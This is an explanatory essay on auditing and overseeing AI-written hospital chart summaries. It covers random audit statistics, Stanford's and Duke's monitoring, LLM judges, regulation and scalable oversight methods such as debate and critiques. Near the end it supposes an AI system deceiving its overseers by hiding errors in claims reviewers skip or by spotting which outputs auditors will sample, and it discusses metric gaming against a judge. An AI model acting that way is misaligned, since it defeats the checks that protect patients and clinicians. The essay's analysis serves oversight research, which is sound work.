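The objection that marks interrupt reading is serious, because a surgeon reads the summary to form a picture of the patient, and she may notice that two claims conflict only if she reads both. But Parambath and colleagues didn't test a version with marks. The interruption must also depend on the number of marks. Marks on six of 40 claims are tolerable, but marks on 85% of the sentences would make the page tiring to read and wouldn't help her choose what to check. The programmers in Vasconcelos and colleagues'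 study preferred shading to exact probabilities and wanted to adjust the cutoff themselves. An adjustable cutoff would also suit clinicians with different amounts of time.

The software could first show the summary without marks, then add them when the surgeon has finished reading. *Iffy-Or-Not* proposes this order for its fallacy highlights, partly to weaken the implied truth effect, but cautions that people resist correction once they have formed a belief. By the time the mark appears, the surgeon may already have planned the operation assuming the patient takes no blood thinner.

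## What can a random audit of a small sample establish?

Highlighting can help a surgeon with a single summary, but a hospital also needs to know how often its summaries are wrong and whether the latest software update has made them worse. It can find out by audit sampling, in which reviewers closely compare a random subset of summaries with the charts and the hospital uses the result to estimate the overall error rate.

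An audit doesn't correct the summaries outside the sample. If reviewers check 300 of 10,000 summaries and the knee patient's is among the other 9,700, her surgeon still won't learn about the apixaban.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a share *p* of all summaries contains a serious error, such as a missing blood thinner. The chance that a random sample of *n* summaries contains no serious errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the reviewers find none, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that result would have a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

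| Summaries reviewed, all clean | 95% upper bound on the serious error rate | Reviewing time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 | 5,000 hours |

*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that physicians took ten minutes on average to rate a summary of three to five earlier visits. Rating a summary of a long chart would take longer.

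A random sample of 300 summaries with no errors rules out error rates above 1%, but it provides almost no evidence about much lower rates. If one summary in 10,000 had an error, a sample of that size would contain no errors 97% of the time. Epic reports 16 million uses of Insights a month, so one serious error in 10,000 uses would mean 1,600 a month.

The total number of summaries hardly affects the bound. A clean sample of 300 rules out nearly the same error rates whether the hospital produced 10,000 summaries or a million. The sample does need to be random, because a hospital that reviews only the summaries clinicians send in will miss errors that nobody noticed.

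The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, 300 clean reviews rule out only rates above 2%. Even if they miss nothing, three serious errors in 300 summaries would give an estimate of 1%, with a true rate that could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. An audit of that size could easily fail to detect a doubling of the error rate.

### Reviewing more of the risky summaries

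A hospital can get more from the same 50 hours by dividing the summaries into groups by risk (stratifying) and sampling the riskier group more heavily. Suppose 1,000 of the month's 10,000 summaries are for patients about to have surgery and, unknown to the hospital, 3% of those summaries and 0.2% of the others contain a serious error.

| | 300 drawn from all summaries | 200 surgical, 100 others |
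|---|---|---|
| Surgical summaries reviewed | about 30 | 200 |
| Serious errors found, on average | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| Upper bound for surgical patients, if that group is clean | 10% | 1.5% |
| Upper bound for all patients, if everything is clean | 1% | 2.7% |

Stratifying finds more than four times as many errors to learn from and gives a much tighter bound for surgical patients, but the hospital knows less about everyone else.

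The reviewers also have to weight their results. If they find six errors among the 200 surgical summaries and one among the 100 others, the raw rate is 7 in 300, or 2.3%. But surgical patients account for only a tenth of the summaries, so the estimate for the hospital is 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.2%.

The hospital should not use the summaries to decide which patients are high-risk. If it put everyone whose summary mentions a blood thinner into the high-risk group, the woman with the bad knee would be classed as low-risk because her summary omits her blood thinner, the same omission that endangers her. Scheduled operations or recent letters from other hospitals would be better criteria.

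### Stanford's 719 summaries

Stanford has published the most detailed monitoring of a chart tool in everyday use. Between September 9 and December 1, 2025, clinicians had 16,427 conversations with its tool, ChatEHR. Shah and colleagues analyzed 1,649 of these conversations, a 10% sample, which contained 2,387 responses, 719 of them summaries. An automated checker adapted from VeriFact found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 0.73 were hallucinations and 1.60 were inaccuracies.

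At that rate, the roughly 7,200 summaries from those 12 weeks contained nearly 17,000 unsupported claims, about 15,000 of them outside the sample. The checker worked from stored logs, so clinicians had probably read even the sampled summaries before anyone counted the errors.

The errors were spread unevenly, which the average doesn't show. Half of the summaries had one unsupported claim or none, so the other half must have averaged about four. If the errors had been scattered at random, only about a third of the summaries would have had one or none. Some kinds of request or chart probably cause most of the errors, and identifying them would be more useful to Stanford than a more exact average.

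In July 2025, during the pilot, the same method had found an average of 2.49 unsupported claims per summary in 447 summaries, 44% of which had one or none. The fall to 2.33 could easily be due to chance, and the group of users had also changed. When the team reviewed the pilot's errors by hand, most concerned the order of events, laboratory values and other numbers, who had done what, or the overall plan of care, such as describing tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem.

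How the team selected the summaries also matters. Shah and colleagues don't specify how they drew the 10%, and they sampled whole conversations, so errors from one clinician's badly worded request may appear several times. A language model decided which responses counted as summaries, and two clinicians who reviewed 100 of its classifications agreed with 69.5% of them on average. The model treated "Summarize this patient's medical history" as a request for a summary but "What is this patient's medical history?" as a question, so the 719 leave out some responses that a clinician would call summaries.

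### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

The paper doesn't report how accurate Stanford's checker is. Unlike VeriFact, which judges single claims, the checker judges overlapping pieces of 500 characters. It explains each verdict in one or two sentences, and a further prompt counts the errors from those explanations. A piece with five errors may be counted as having fewer because the explanation is so short, and an error where two pieces overlap may be counted twice.

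The checker's mistakes go straight into the estimate. The number of real errors per summary is

*F* × *P* + *S* × *M*

where *F* is the number of claims the checker flags, *P* is the share of flags that are right, *S* is the number of claims it passes, and *M* is the share of those that are wrong.

At Duke, about 35% of the judge's flags were right, and up to about 1.8% of the claims it passed could have been wrong. If Stanford's checker performed the same way and an average summary had 30 claims, the real figure would be between 0.8 and 1.3 errors per summary, not 2.33. Duke's judge ran on a different model, so this estimate doesn't correct Stanford's result, but it shows that the correction could be larger than any change Stanford is likely to see from one quarter to the next.

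To find its own values, Stanford would need clinicians to check a random subset of both the flagged and the passed claims. Here is how that could turn out, with invented results and the same assumption of 30 claims per summary:

| | Claims in the 719 summaries | Checked by clinicians | Wrong | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,675 | 200 | 80 (40%) | 670 |
| Passed | 19,895 | 400 | 4 (1%) | 199 |
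| Total | 21,570 | 600 | | 869, or 1.2 per summary |

The audit would take 24 hours at 2.4 minutes per claim, the pace of the clinicians who labeled VeriFact's test set. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the claims the checker passed. Four errors in a sample of 400 are consistent with anything from about 80 to 500 errors in the whole group, so the hospital should have its reviewers devote much of their time to these claims, even though nearly all of them are correct. This work is tedious, and reviewers may stop paying attention. They also shouldn't know which claims the checker flagged, since that could sway them.

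### A scorecard for physicians

Counting unsupported claims doesn't measure omissions or usefulness. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin developed the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument (PDSQI-9) to cover these as well. A reviewer uses five-point scales to rate whether a summary is cited, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct and synthesized, meaning that it combines facts into an overall picture. The ninth item is a yes-or-no question about stigmatizing language. The accuracy item is meant to capture hallucinations, and the thoroughness item is meant to capture omissions.

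In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), seven physicians gave 779 ratings. The ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.867, where 1 would mean that all the variation in scores came from the summaries rather than the raters. Krippendorff's alpha, a stricter measure, was 0.575. An alpha of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and researchers conventionally require at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. For the accuracy item, alpha was only 0.394.

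A low alpha can arise when nearly all summaries deserve similar scores, so it doesn't prove that the physicians were careless. But auditors care most about accuracy, and on this evidence a single physician's accuracy score is a weak basis for judging a summary. Having several physicians rate each summary would help, but each rating would take about ten minutes.

Croxford's team, which includes developers of the scorecard and several Epic employees, then tested whether a language model could fill it in. OpenAI's o3-mini performed best, taking 22 seconds and costing about five cents per rating. On 40 test summaries, its intraclass correlation with the physicians was 0.818 (95% confidence interval, 0.772 to 0.854). That figure compares the median of seven runs of the model with the median of the seven physicians' scores. A hospital that runs the model only once may get less reliable scores.

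Adding more models to the panel didn't help. When several discussed each summary, the best correlation was 0.768. In one case, two models scored a summary's organization 5 out of 5, and the model in charge adopted that score, although the physicians' median was 3. The single judge had also given it a 3, after detecting that one event was out of order.

UW Health's *UW researchers build AI ‘judge’ to grade AI-written patient summaries* (2026) announced that any health system, even one that doesn't use Epic, could get the scorecard and the judging software free from Epic's open-source repository. The prompt had been in the repository since at least 2025. UW Health uses the judge to monitor both the AI summaries and the draft clinic notes in its own system, and Epic has built the scorecard into its evaluation tools.

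Because each rating costs cents, a hospital could run the judge on every summary and have physicians check only a random sample of its scores. This would still produce an average rating rather than an error rate, so a hospital whose summaries average 4.6 out of 5 for accuracy wouldn't know how many of them omit a blood thinner.

### Duke's cycle

Duke's clinicians review a sample of Scout's everyday outputs as well as those for each new use. These cases are added to a reference set, and staff rerun their LLM judge on that set after a model or prompt changes. Gao and colleagues describe the hand-checked outputs from their trial as the start of this set. When the judge finds a problem, the case goes back to the clinicians.

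Retesting the same cases is a good way to notice that an update has broken something, because the charts and correct answers stay fixed. But the reference set has to be large. If a new model introduces a serious error into 2% of summaries, there is a 36% chance that the error won't appear in any of 50 reference cases.

Liao and Chen (2026), in *Clinical Practice Enhanced by AI Grand Rounds*, a lecture at UW Health, name data shift, metric gaming and judge bias as common pitfalls in evaluating clinical summaries. Data shift makes reference cases outdated. Charts change as hospitals adopt new templates and ambient scribes, so a tool may keep passing on old charts while it gets worse on new ones. Metric gaming occurs if developers adjust a prompt until every reference case passes, and the score will then overstate how well the tool does on other patients. Duke's sampling of everyday outputs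 protects against both problems if the sample is random and large enough.

The reference set is most useful for fixed tasks. Stanford has one for each of ChatEHR's seven automations, and each automation runs its own prompt on many patients. Shah and colleagues found such benchmarks insufficient for the chat window, where clinicians can ask anything, so they sample real conversations.

### Why thumbs-up feedback is no substitute

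ChatEHR users can rate any response with a thumbs up or down. About 5% of them do so, and two-thirds of their ratings are positive. In Duke's pilot, users rated 277 of 6,641 interactions (4.2%) and gave 62.5% of those a 4 or 5 out of 5.

These percentages could be far from the true level of satisfaction. Suppose a third of the ratings are negative, as at Stanford. If dissatisfied users are three times as likely to leave a rating, only 14% of all users are dissatisfied. If satisfied users are three times as likely, the figure is 60%. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from who responds. In a random audit, the hospital picks summaries at random, so reviewers' opinions of the tool don't affect which ones are examined.

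Users can also report only the errors they notice. A surgeon who reads that her patient's hemoglobin is 13.1 and doesn't open the link may well give the summary a thumbs up even if the number is wrong.

User feedback is still worth collecting because it can point to possible errors. ChatEHR users who give a thumbs down can describe the error, and a hospital can add such cases to its reference set. At Stanford, 72.6% of ratings were positive for summaries of a patient's history, compared with 95.6% for answers about barriers to discharge. The lower figure is a reason to audit the history summaries first, though people asking about discharge may rate answers more generously.

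### When to audit again

An audit applies only to the software that produced the summaries. If a hospital finds no errors in 300 summaries and then switches to a new model, the 1% bound no longer applies, even if the new model is generally better. The same is true if the hospital changes the prompt or which notes reach the model, as Duke did when it moved to a two-year window.

Stanford reruns an automation's benchmark whenever its model is due for an update or withdrawal. The team also periodically re-extracts some of the reference patients' data and compares it with the original, which can reveal a failed data feed even when the model is working normally. Hospitals that buy their software may not know when it changes. CHAI's testing framework therefore has fields for how often to monitor a tool, whether the developer or the hospital should do it, and when one should notify the other of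 a significant change.

Some changes happen without an update, so hospitals also need to test on a regular schedule. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose one statistical test for changes in the data and another for a decline in performance. The distinction matters because charts, for example, can become longer without the summaries getting worse. A hospital that tests for a decline every month at the usual 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed, so it needs a stricter threshold for each test.

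### Who pays, and how many hospitals do it

Stanford values physicians' time at $120 an hour, so reviewing 300 summaries at ten minutes each costs about $6,000. That is about what ChatEHR's language models cost over four months, at $1,500 a month. The Wisconsin judge could rate all 7,200 summaries from Stanford's 12 weeks for about $360, or somewhat more if the charts are long.

In the published examples, the hospital pays. Stanford, Duke and UW Health have their own data scientists and researchers, and Majid Afshar, who led the Wisconsin work, told UW Health that developing and testing such evaluation tools and training people to use them can cost a lot. Hospitals have this problem outside AI too. Hudson, James and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, write that the time it takes to read clinical text by hand limits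 hospitals' efforts to improve quality. A small hospital can download the free judge, but it still needs clinicians to find out how often the judge is wrong on that hospital's charts.

A vendor could spread the cost of an audit over all its customers, but it has less reason to publicize bad results. Its audit also can't fully replace local ones, because templates, outside documents and patients differ between hospitals.

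It is harder to establish how many hospitals audit their summaries at all. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the U.S. Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. That figure is a poor guide to what hospitals do with chart summaries because it describes developers' plans for registered tools, but it suggests that monitoring is not yet routine. Dolin and colleagues also describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

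Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026) goes further, claiming that systematic evaluation is "essentially absent" for the five most widely used vendors' tools. Idem Labs sells independent audits, so its paper is better treated as a source of leads than as evidence. According to the paper, a May 2026 audit by Ontario's Auditor General found inaccuracies in all 20 AI scribes approved for the province's doctors. If that is right, hospitals have good reason to test their own scribes. But finding at least one error in every product doesn't show how often each one makes errors. To estimate that, a hospital needs to check a random sample of its own notes.

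## What do these summaries show about overseeing AI output that people cannot check?

An audit can show a hospital how often its summaries are wrong, but each patient still depends on the clinician who accepts the summary. She signs the discharge summary that the software drafted, or a clinic note that relies on its account of the chart, and later readers take her signature to mean that the document is accurate. There is an argument that they shouldn't:

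1. A full check of the summary costs about as much as the work it saves, so clinicians rarely do one.
2. A partial check reaches only what the summary shows.
3. Errors that get through seldom come back to the person who signed.
4. A signature is therefore weak evidence that the summary is right.

The same argument would apply to AI-written computer code or legal research. Medical charts are a good place to test it because researchers have already measured many of the error rates and much of the effort that checking takes.

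### Does a full check cost as much as the work saved?

To check a summary for omissions, a surgeon has to read the whole chart, and after that doesn't need the summary.

Checking what the summary states is much quicker, because confirming a fact usually takes less time than finding it. Participants in the Duke trial finished faster with Scout, even counting the time they spent checking, and their work was about as accurate, so useful checks must take less time than the work they replace.

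Clinicians report different experiences of checking AI output. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, analyzed 64 Reddit threads, seven of them about AI in documentation or communication. One clinician always read the generated summary, checked the details of consultations and added what was missing, and still estimated that the tool had at least halved the time taken. A physician in another thread had given up on AI scribes because every note needed review, and because they used note-writing to organize and check their own thinking.

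A third clinician, who worked in rehabilitation, had received an AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital. It was well written and listed the medicines the patient had started, but it didn't explain why doctors had chosen an unusual combination of painkillers, or say whether the patient had had a seizure that would account for another drug. Every claim in such a summary could pass a check, but the reader would still have to go back to the source records to find the missing reasons, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

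These anonymous accounts come from people who chose to post, so they show that such experiences occur but not how often. Atiku and colleagues found that 15 of the 64 threads should not have passed their own screening, though none of the 15 contributed to the findings.

Clinicians in one thread predicted that managers would turn any time saved into a larger caseload. If they did, clinicians couldn't use that time to open the source links. A tool could therefore pass a trial in which people had time to check its summaries, then be used in a clinic where they don't.

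### Does a partial check reach only what the summary shows?

A surgeon who checks a summary by opening its links or following its highlights can miss what it leaves out. Checks that start from the patient or the chart can catch these omissions. The surgeon can ask the woman with the bad knee which medicines she takes and learn about the apixaban that way. Software such as Lin and colleagues' program can also search the notes for important sentences that the summary lacks.

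The patient may not remember which antibiotic caused her reaction, and the software can't find a letter it never received. Some knowledge isn't in the chart. In one of the Reddit threads, a parent described how nurses had persuaded a doctor to leave a premature baby's feeding tube in for one more day. Atiku and colleagues point out that if nobody writes down this kind of reasoning, a person checking an AI-written discharge summary would have to talk to the nurses and parents. This is an inference from how the work is organized, since none of the threads described AI-written discharge summaries for newborns.

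### Do errors come back to the person who signed?

Nobody appears to have measured how much clinicians learn from experience about the reliability of chart summaries, but a rough calculation with invented numbers suggests they would learn little. Suppose one in 100 of the summaries a clinician accepts contains a serious error, one in ten of those errors has an effect that anyone notices, and someone traces half of those effects to the summary and tells her. She would hear of one error per 2,000 summaries, or one a year if she accepts ten a day over 200 working days. If an update doubled the error rate, she would hear of two a year, which she couldn't distinguish from bad luck.

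Some errors do surface quickly because another step in the patient's care catches them. If a summary gives the hemoglobin as 13.1, the anesthesiologist will probably see the real value of 10.1 before the operation. The clinician's own check matters most for errors that no other step would catch, but she hears least about those.

In the rehabilitation case, a doctor at another institution noticed the problem and posted about it on Reddit. The page doesn't record whether the person who signed the summary ever found out about the problem. Even a clinician who does find out may be able to correct only that one document. Atiku and colleagues distinguish this from authority over the system, such as the power to change a prompt or suspend a tool. They recommend that reports of recurring faults go to a named person with a duty to respond.

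### What a signature is worth

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 summaries contain an error that matters. In the *CARE* study, clinicians fixed about half of the hallucinated sentences. If clinicians in practice do as well with every kind of error, about 50 wrong summaries remain after review. If they sign without looking, 100 remain. All 1,000 are signed either way, so a later reader can't tell whether a summary was checked.

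The conclusion therefore holds, but in a limited form. Review can halve the number of errors, but a hospital can't tell from a signature whether that review happened. It could estimate how reliable its signatures are by testing whether reviewers catch planted errors.

One good objection is that a signature also assigns responsibility. A clinician who will have to answer for a mistake has a reason to look for it, even if nobody can tell afterwards whether she did. But responsibility doesn't give her more time to look, and it can't help her find a letter that the software never opened.

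The other objection is that signatures were weak evidence long before AI. Doctors copied outdated text into notes and signed them, and senior doctors signed notes written by residents. In the British study of simulated records, reviewers found about as many inaccuracies in doctors' summaries as in GPT-4's. This is a fair reason not to hold AI summaries to a standard that earlier records did not meet. But a signature on a summary that a doctor wrote herself implies that somebody read at least part of the record, whereas nobody may have read it if software wrote the summary. The same model also writes for thousands of patients, so a single fault can appear in many charts.

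Atiku and colleagues use the term "oversight asymmetry" for cases in which a particular person has to verify an AI output but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do it. The definition is useful because it can be applied to each task separately. The surgeon can easily verify the hemoglobin, since the link opens the result, reading it takes seconds and she can postpone the operation. But she would struggle to verify that the summary is complete, because she doesn't have the letter or the hours it would take to find it. The rule that the clinician must verify the summary does not distinguish between these tasks.

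### What regulators and laws ask for

Atiku, that study's lead author, also examined 74 official documents from health departments, regulators and health systems, 13 of which deal directly with AI scribes. In those 13, the main safeguard is that the clinician checks the note. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health, for example, expects clinicians to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete". But few of the documents specify how long a careful review should take, or whether the clinician should compare the note with her memory, the transcript or the audio.

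Atiku uses the term "drafting fiction" for the convention that AI-written text counts as a draft until a clinician approves it, and that approval turns it into a medical record. Ontario's privacy commissioner goes furthest in building this into software, with guidance that systems should flag unreviewed text and block its disclosure until someone has reviewed it. This stops a note from entering the record unseen, but the software can detect only that someone approved the text, not how carefully they read it.

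A fixed routine for checking summaries may not be enough. In a test report, a digital health center in southwest England found errors in the summaries of every scribe it tested and concluded that clinicians must always check them. Accuracy also changed as suppliers updated their software, so a clinician who learned in spring which mistakes to look for may be looking for the wrong ones by autumn. Atiku also found little guidance on when staff should report an omission or hallucination as an incident, which is one reason the person who signed a summary may not learn of its errors.

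Atiku coded all the documents alone, and the study can't show what hospitals do. The guidance is also about conversations that the clinician took part in. Checking that a summary is complete is far more demanding when it covers someone else's notes.

#### The right to review the basis

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that gives American clinicians recommendations can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. In its 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the user has too little time to consider other information. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, but the condition is in the statute.

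A source link is close to what this condition describes. But the condition concerns whether a clinician can review the basis, not whether they do, and clinicians may not open the links. The condition is also hard to apply to omissions, because a missing fact has no basis to display. The provision may not cover a summary that makes no recommendations.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, whose duties for medical devices have not yet taken effect, deals more with the person overseeing the system. As Atiku and colleagues describe it, people who oversee a high-risk system must understand what it can and can't do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly and be able to override or stop it. A documentation tool is high-risk if it qualifies as a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment before sale, but writing clinical text doesn't by itself make it high-risk. The article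 may therefore never apply to many chart summarizers, although its list would be a sensible starting point for a hospital's own training.

#### The American label that is going away

The United States is meanwhile reducing what developers have to disclose. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the electronic record systems that hospitals need for full Medicare payments. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that since January 2025, developers of certified systems that include predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, have had to make 31 facts about each tool available to users, including its intended use, known risks, underlying data and performance. The US health department (HHS, 2023) said the aim was to give clinicians "a consistent, baseline set of information" about the algorithms they use.

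On October 28, 2026, ONC published a rule, HTI-5, that removes these requirements and the duty to manage the tools' risks, effective December 28. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC's reasoning relied on developers' accounts of low engagement among clinical users. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

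Low use by clinicians is a weak reason to remove the label, because one hospital specialist who reads it can set the rules for every clinician there. Still, the loss for chart summaries may be modest. The usual examples of tools under the requirement were alerts and risk scores, and it is less clear how far it covered summarizers. The surgeon also could not have learned about the apixaban from any label. But a label can include an error rate, which a hospital needs to decide how much checking is worthwhile.

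Hospitals will now have to obtain that figure through contracts or their own audits. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that commenters warned the rule would shift the work of verifying products from developers to the hospitals that buy them. Epic has said it will keep giving its customers AI transparency documents and evaluation tools, according to Becker's Hospital Review. A large hospital group can probably insist on the same from other vendors, but a small clinic may not be able to.

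### Four methods from scalable oversight research

AI researchers call the more general version of this problem scalable oversight, and they have studied methods for supervising AI output that people can't check directly or in full. Most of these methods already have counterparts in chart summaries.

#### Sandwiching

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) describes a way to test such methods before anyone depends on them. Researchers choose a task at which a model beats ordinary people but not experts. The ordinary people then try to get good answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers use the experts' answers only to grade the results. In one test, participants answered questions about long passages that they didn't have time to read properly. Participants using a chat assistant they knew was unreliable scored higher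 than both the assistant alone and people working without it.

The Duke trial has nearly the same design, with senior physicians as the graders. Unlike a full sandwiching experiment, it has no group in which Scout's answers go unchecked. Adding one would take little extra work because the software would produce the answers on its own. Comparing errors in the checked and unchecked answers would show what the human check contributed.

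#### Decomposition

A task that is too big to check as a whole may consist of steps that are small enough to check. Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A model summarized short sections of a book, then summarized those summaries until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each summary against the text it summarized without reading the book.

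VeriFact does something similar by splitting a summary into single claims, as do Verma and colleagues by extracting facts from one note at a time. The method works well for false statements but poorly for omissions, because losses accumulate across steps. If each of three steps keeps 80% of the important facts, only 51% remain, although every step looks fairly good by itself. The summaries of summaries at NYU Langone had a related weakness, because no single step had all the information.

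#### Critiques

A model can also point out possible faults for a person to judge. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues had models criticize text summaries, and people who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues found that models caught more mistakes in code than paid human reviewers but also reported mistakes that weren't there. Teams of one person and one model caught about as many mistakes as the model alone, with fewer false reports.

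The 2026 results on clinical text are less encouraging. The flags in the *CARE* study didn't clearly help clinicians remove hallucinations, and Fox and colleagues' improved judges still missed most notes with an omission. Current critics are weakest at finding omissions, the errors the surgeon most needs them to catch.

#### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person who knows less than either decides who is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018, on the theory that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. Khan and colleagues tested it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) with questions about stories the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without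 a debate.

Debate would suit chart summaries, though no hospital appears to have published a test of it. One model would argue that the knee patient's summary is safe to rely on for the operation, and the other would search the chart for evidence that it isn't. The second model could win by showing the surgeon the letter about apixaban, and the surgeon would need to read only that letter. A link helps the surgeon check what the summary includes, but the second model searches the chart itself, so it can also find what the summary omits. Debate would fail if neither model had access to the letter. A debater could also mislead the surgeon by accurately quoting an outdated note, unless its opponent found the newer one.

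| Method | Closest counterpart for charts | Main weakness there |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | The Duke trial | No group with unchecked AI answers |
| Decomposition | VeriFact's single claims; Verma and colleagues' grid of facts | Omissions accumulate from step to step |
| Critiques | Flags in *CARE*; the list of likely omissions by Lin and colleagues | Poor at noticing what is missing |
| Debate | None published | Useless if the key document reaches neither model |

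#### Results from 2025

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives reason for caution. It tested weaker models overseeing stronger ones in four games and measured the skill gap using Elo, the chess rating system. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger chess player would be expected to score about 91% of the points, oversight succeeded in about 52% of debates but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games.

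That result has little bearing on today's chart summaries, because the surgeon is at least as good at medicine as the software and is only slower at reading. If someone shows her the right page, she can usually judge it better than the software can. Her problem is finding that page, which is much easier than judging an argument she can't follow.

Goel and colleagues' *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* bears more directly on hospitals. It found that model judges favor models similar to themselves, and that different models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. A hospital can choose a judge from a different company than the one whose model writes its summaries, but this evidence suggests that the protection will weaken as models improve.

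### Why charts are a useful test bed

Researchers can find out whether an overseer judged a chart summary correctly by having physicians read the whole chart. A median Wisconsin emergency chart takes about four hours to read, so having two physicians each read 50 such charts would take 400 hours in total and cost $48,000 at Stanford's figure of $120 an hour. Researchers could then give other clinicians two minutes to check each summary using links, highlights, critiques or debate, and count the errors that remain with each method. For many tasks that people may one day hand to AI, such as designing a long research program, researchers could not produce an answer key this way, however much they read.

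Clinicians also work under real time pressure, and researchers don't have to invent their mistakes. Real charts contain contradictions, copied text and missing documents, unlike most tidy benchmarks. The main practical obstacle is access, because privacy rules keep most charts inside hospitals. The Boston records used to test VeriFact date from 2001 to 2012, before ambient scribes and much of today's copied text.

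#### Findings that would not transfer

Even here, the answer key is imperfect because the chart may be wrong about the patient, but it is good enough to compare methods. Methods such as source links, which work only because the evidence sits in one searchable place, may not help with a forecast or a plan, because there is no passage to check it against.

Chart summarizers also have no reason to hide their mistakes. They misread headings and rely on old notes whether or not anyone is checking. A system trying to deceive its overseers could put its errors in the claims they tend to skip. Highlighting would then make oversight worse by directing attention away from the errors. A random audit would work better, provided the system couldn't tell which outputs the auditors would pick and the auditors could recognize the errors.

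A milder version of this problem can arise without any intent to deceive. Suppose an LLM judge notices 80% of errors, and a developer rewrites every summary until the judge passes it. If the rewriting introduces no new errors, a fifth of the original errors remain. The judge will report none of them because it can't detect them, so its score no longer measures how many errors remain. Researchers could safely study both versions on past patients' charts by having one model write errors designed to get past a particular check and counting how many do.

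The stakes also differ in size. A wrong summary can kill someone, but it usually harms one patient at a time, so a hospital can start with 30 clinicians, count the errors and stop if there are too many. An average error rate is a sensible guide to a decision that people make thousands of times, but it would be a poor guide to an AI system whose worst mistake couldn't be undone. Finding no errors in an audit of 300 outputs would give very little reassurance that such a system was safe.
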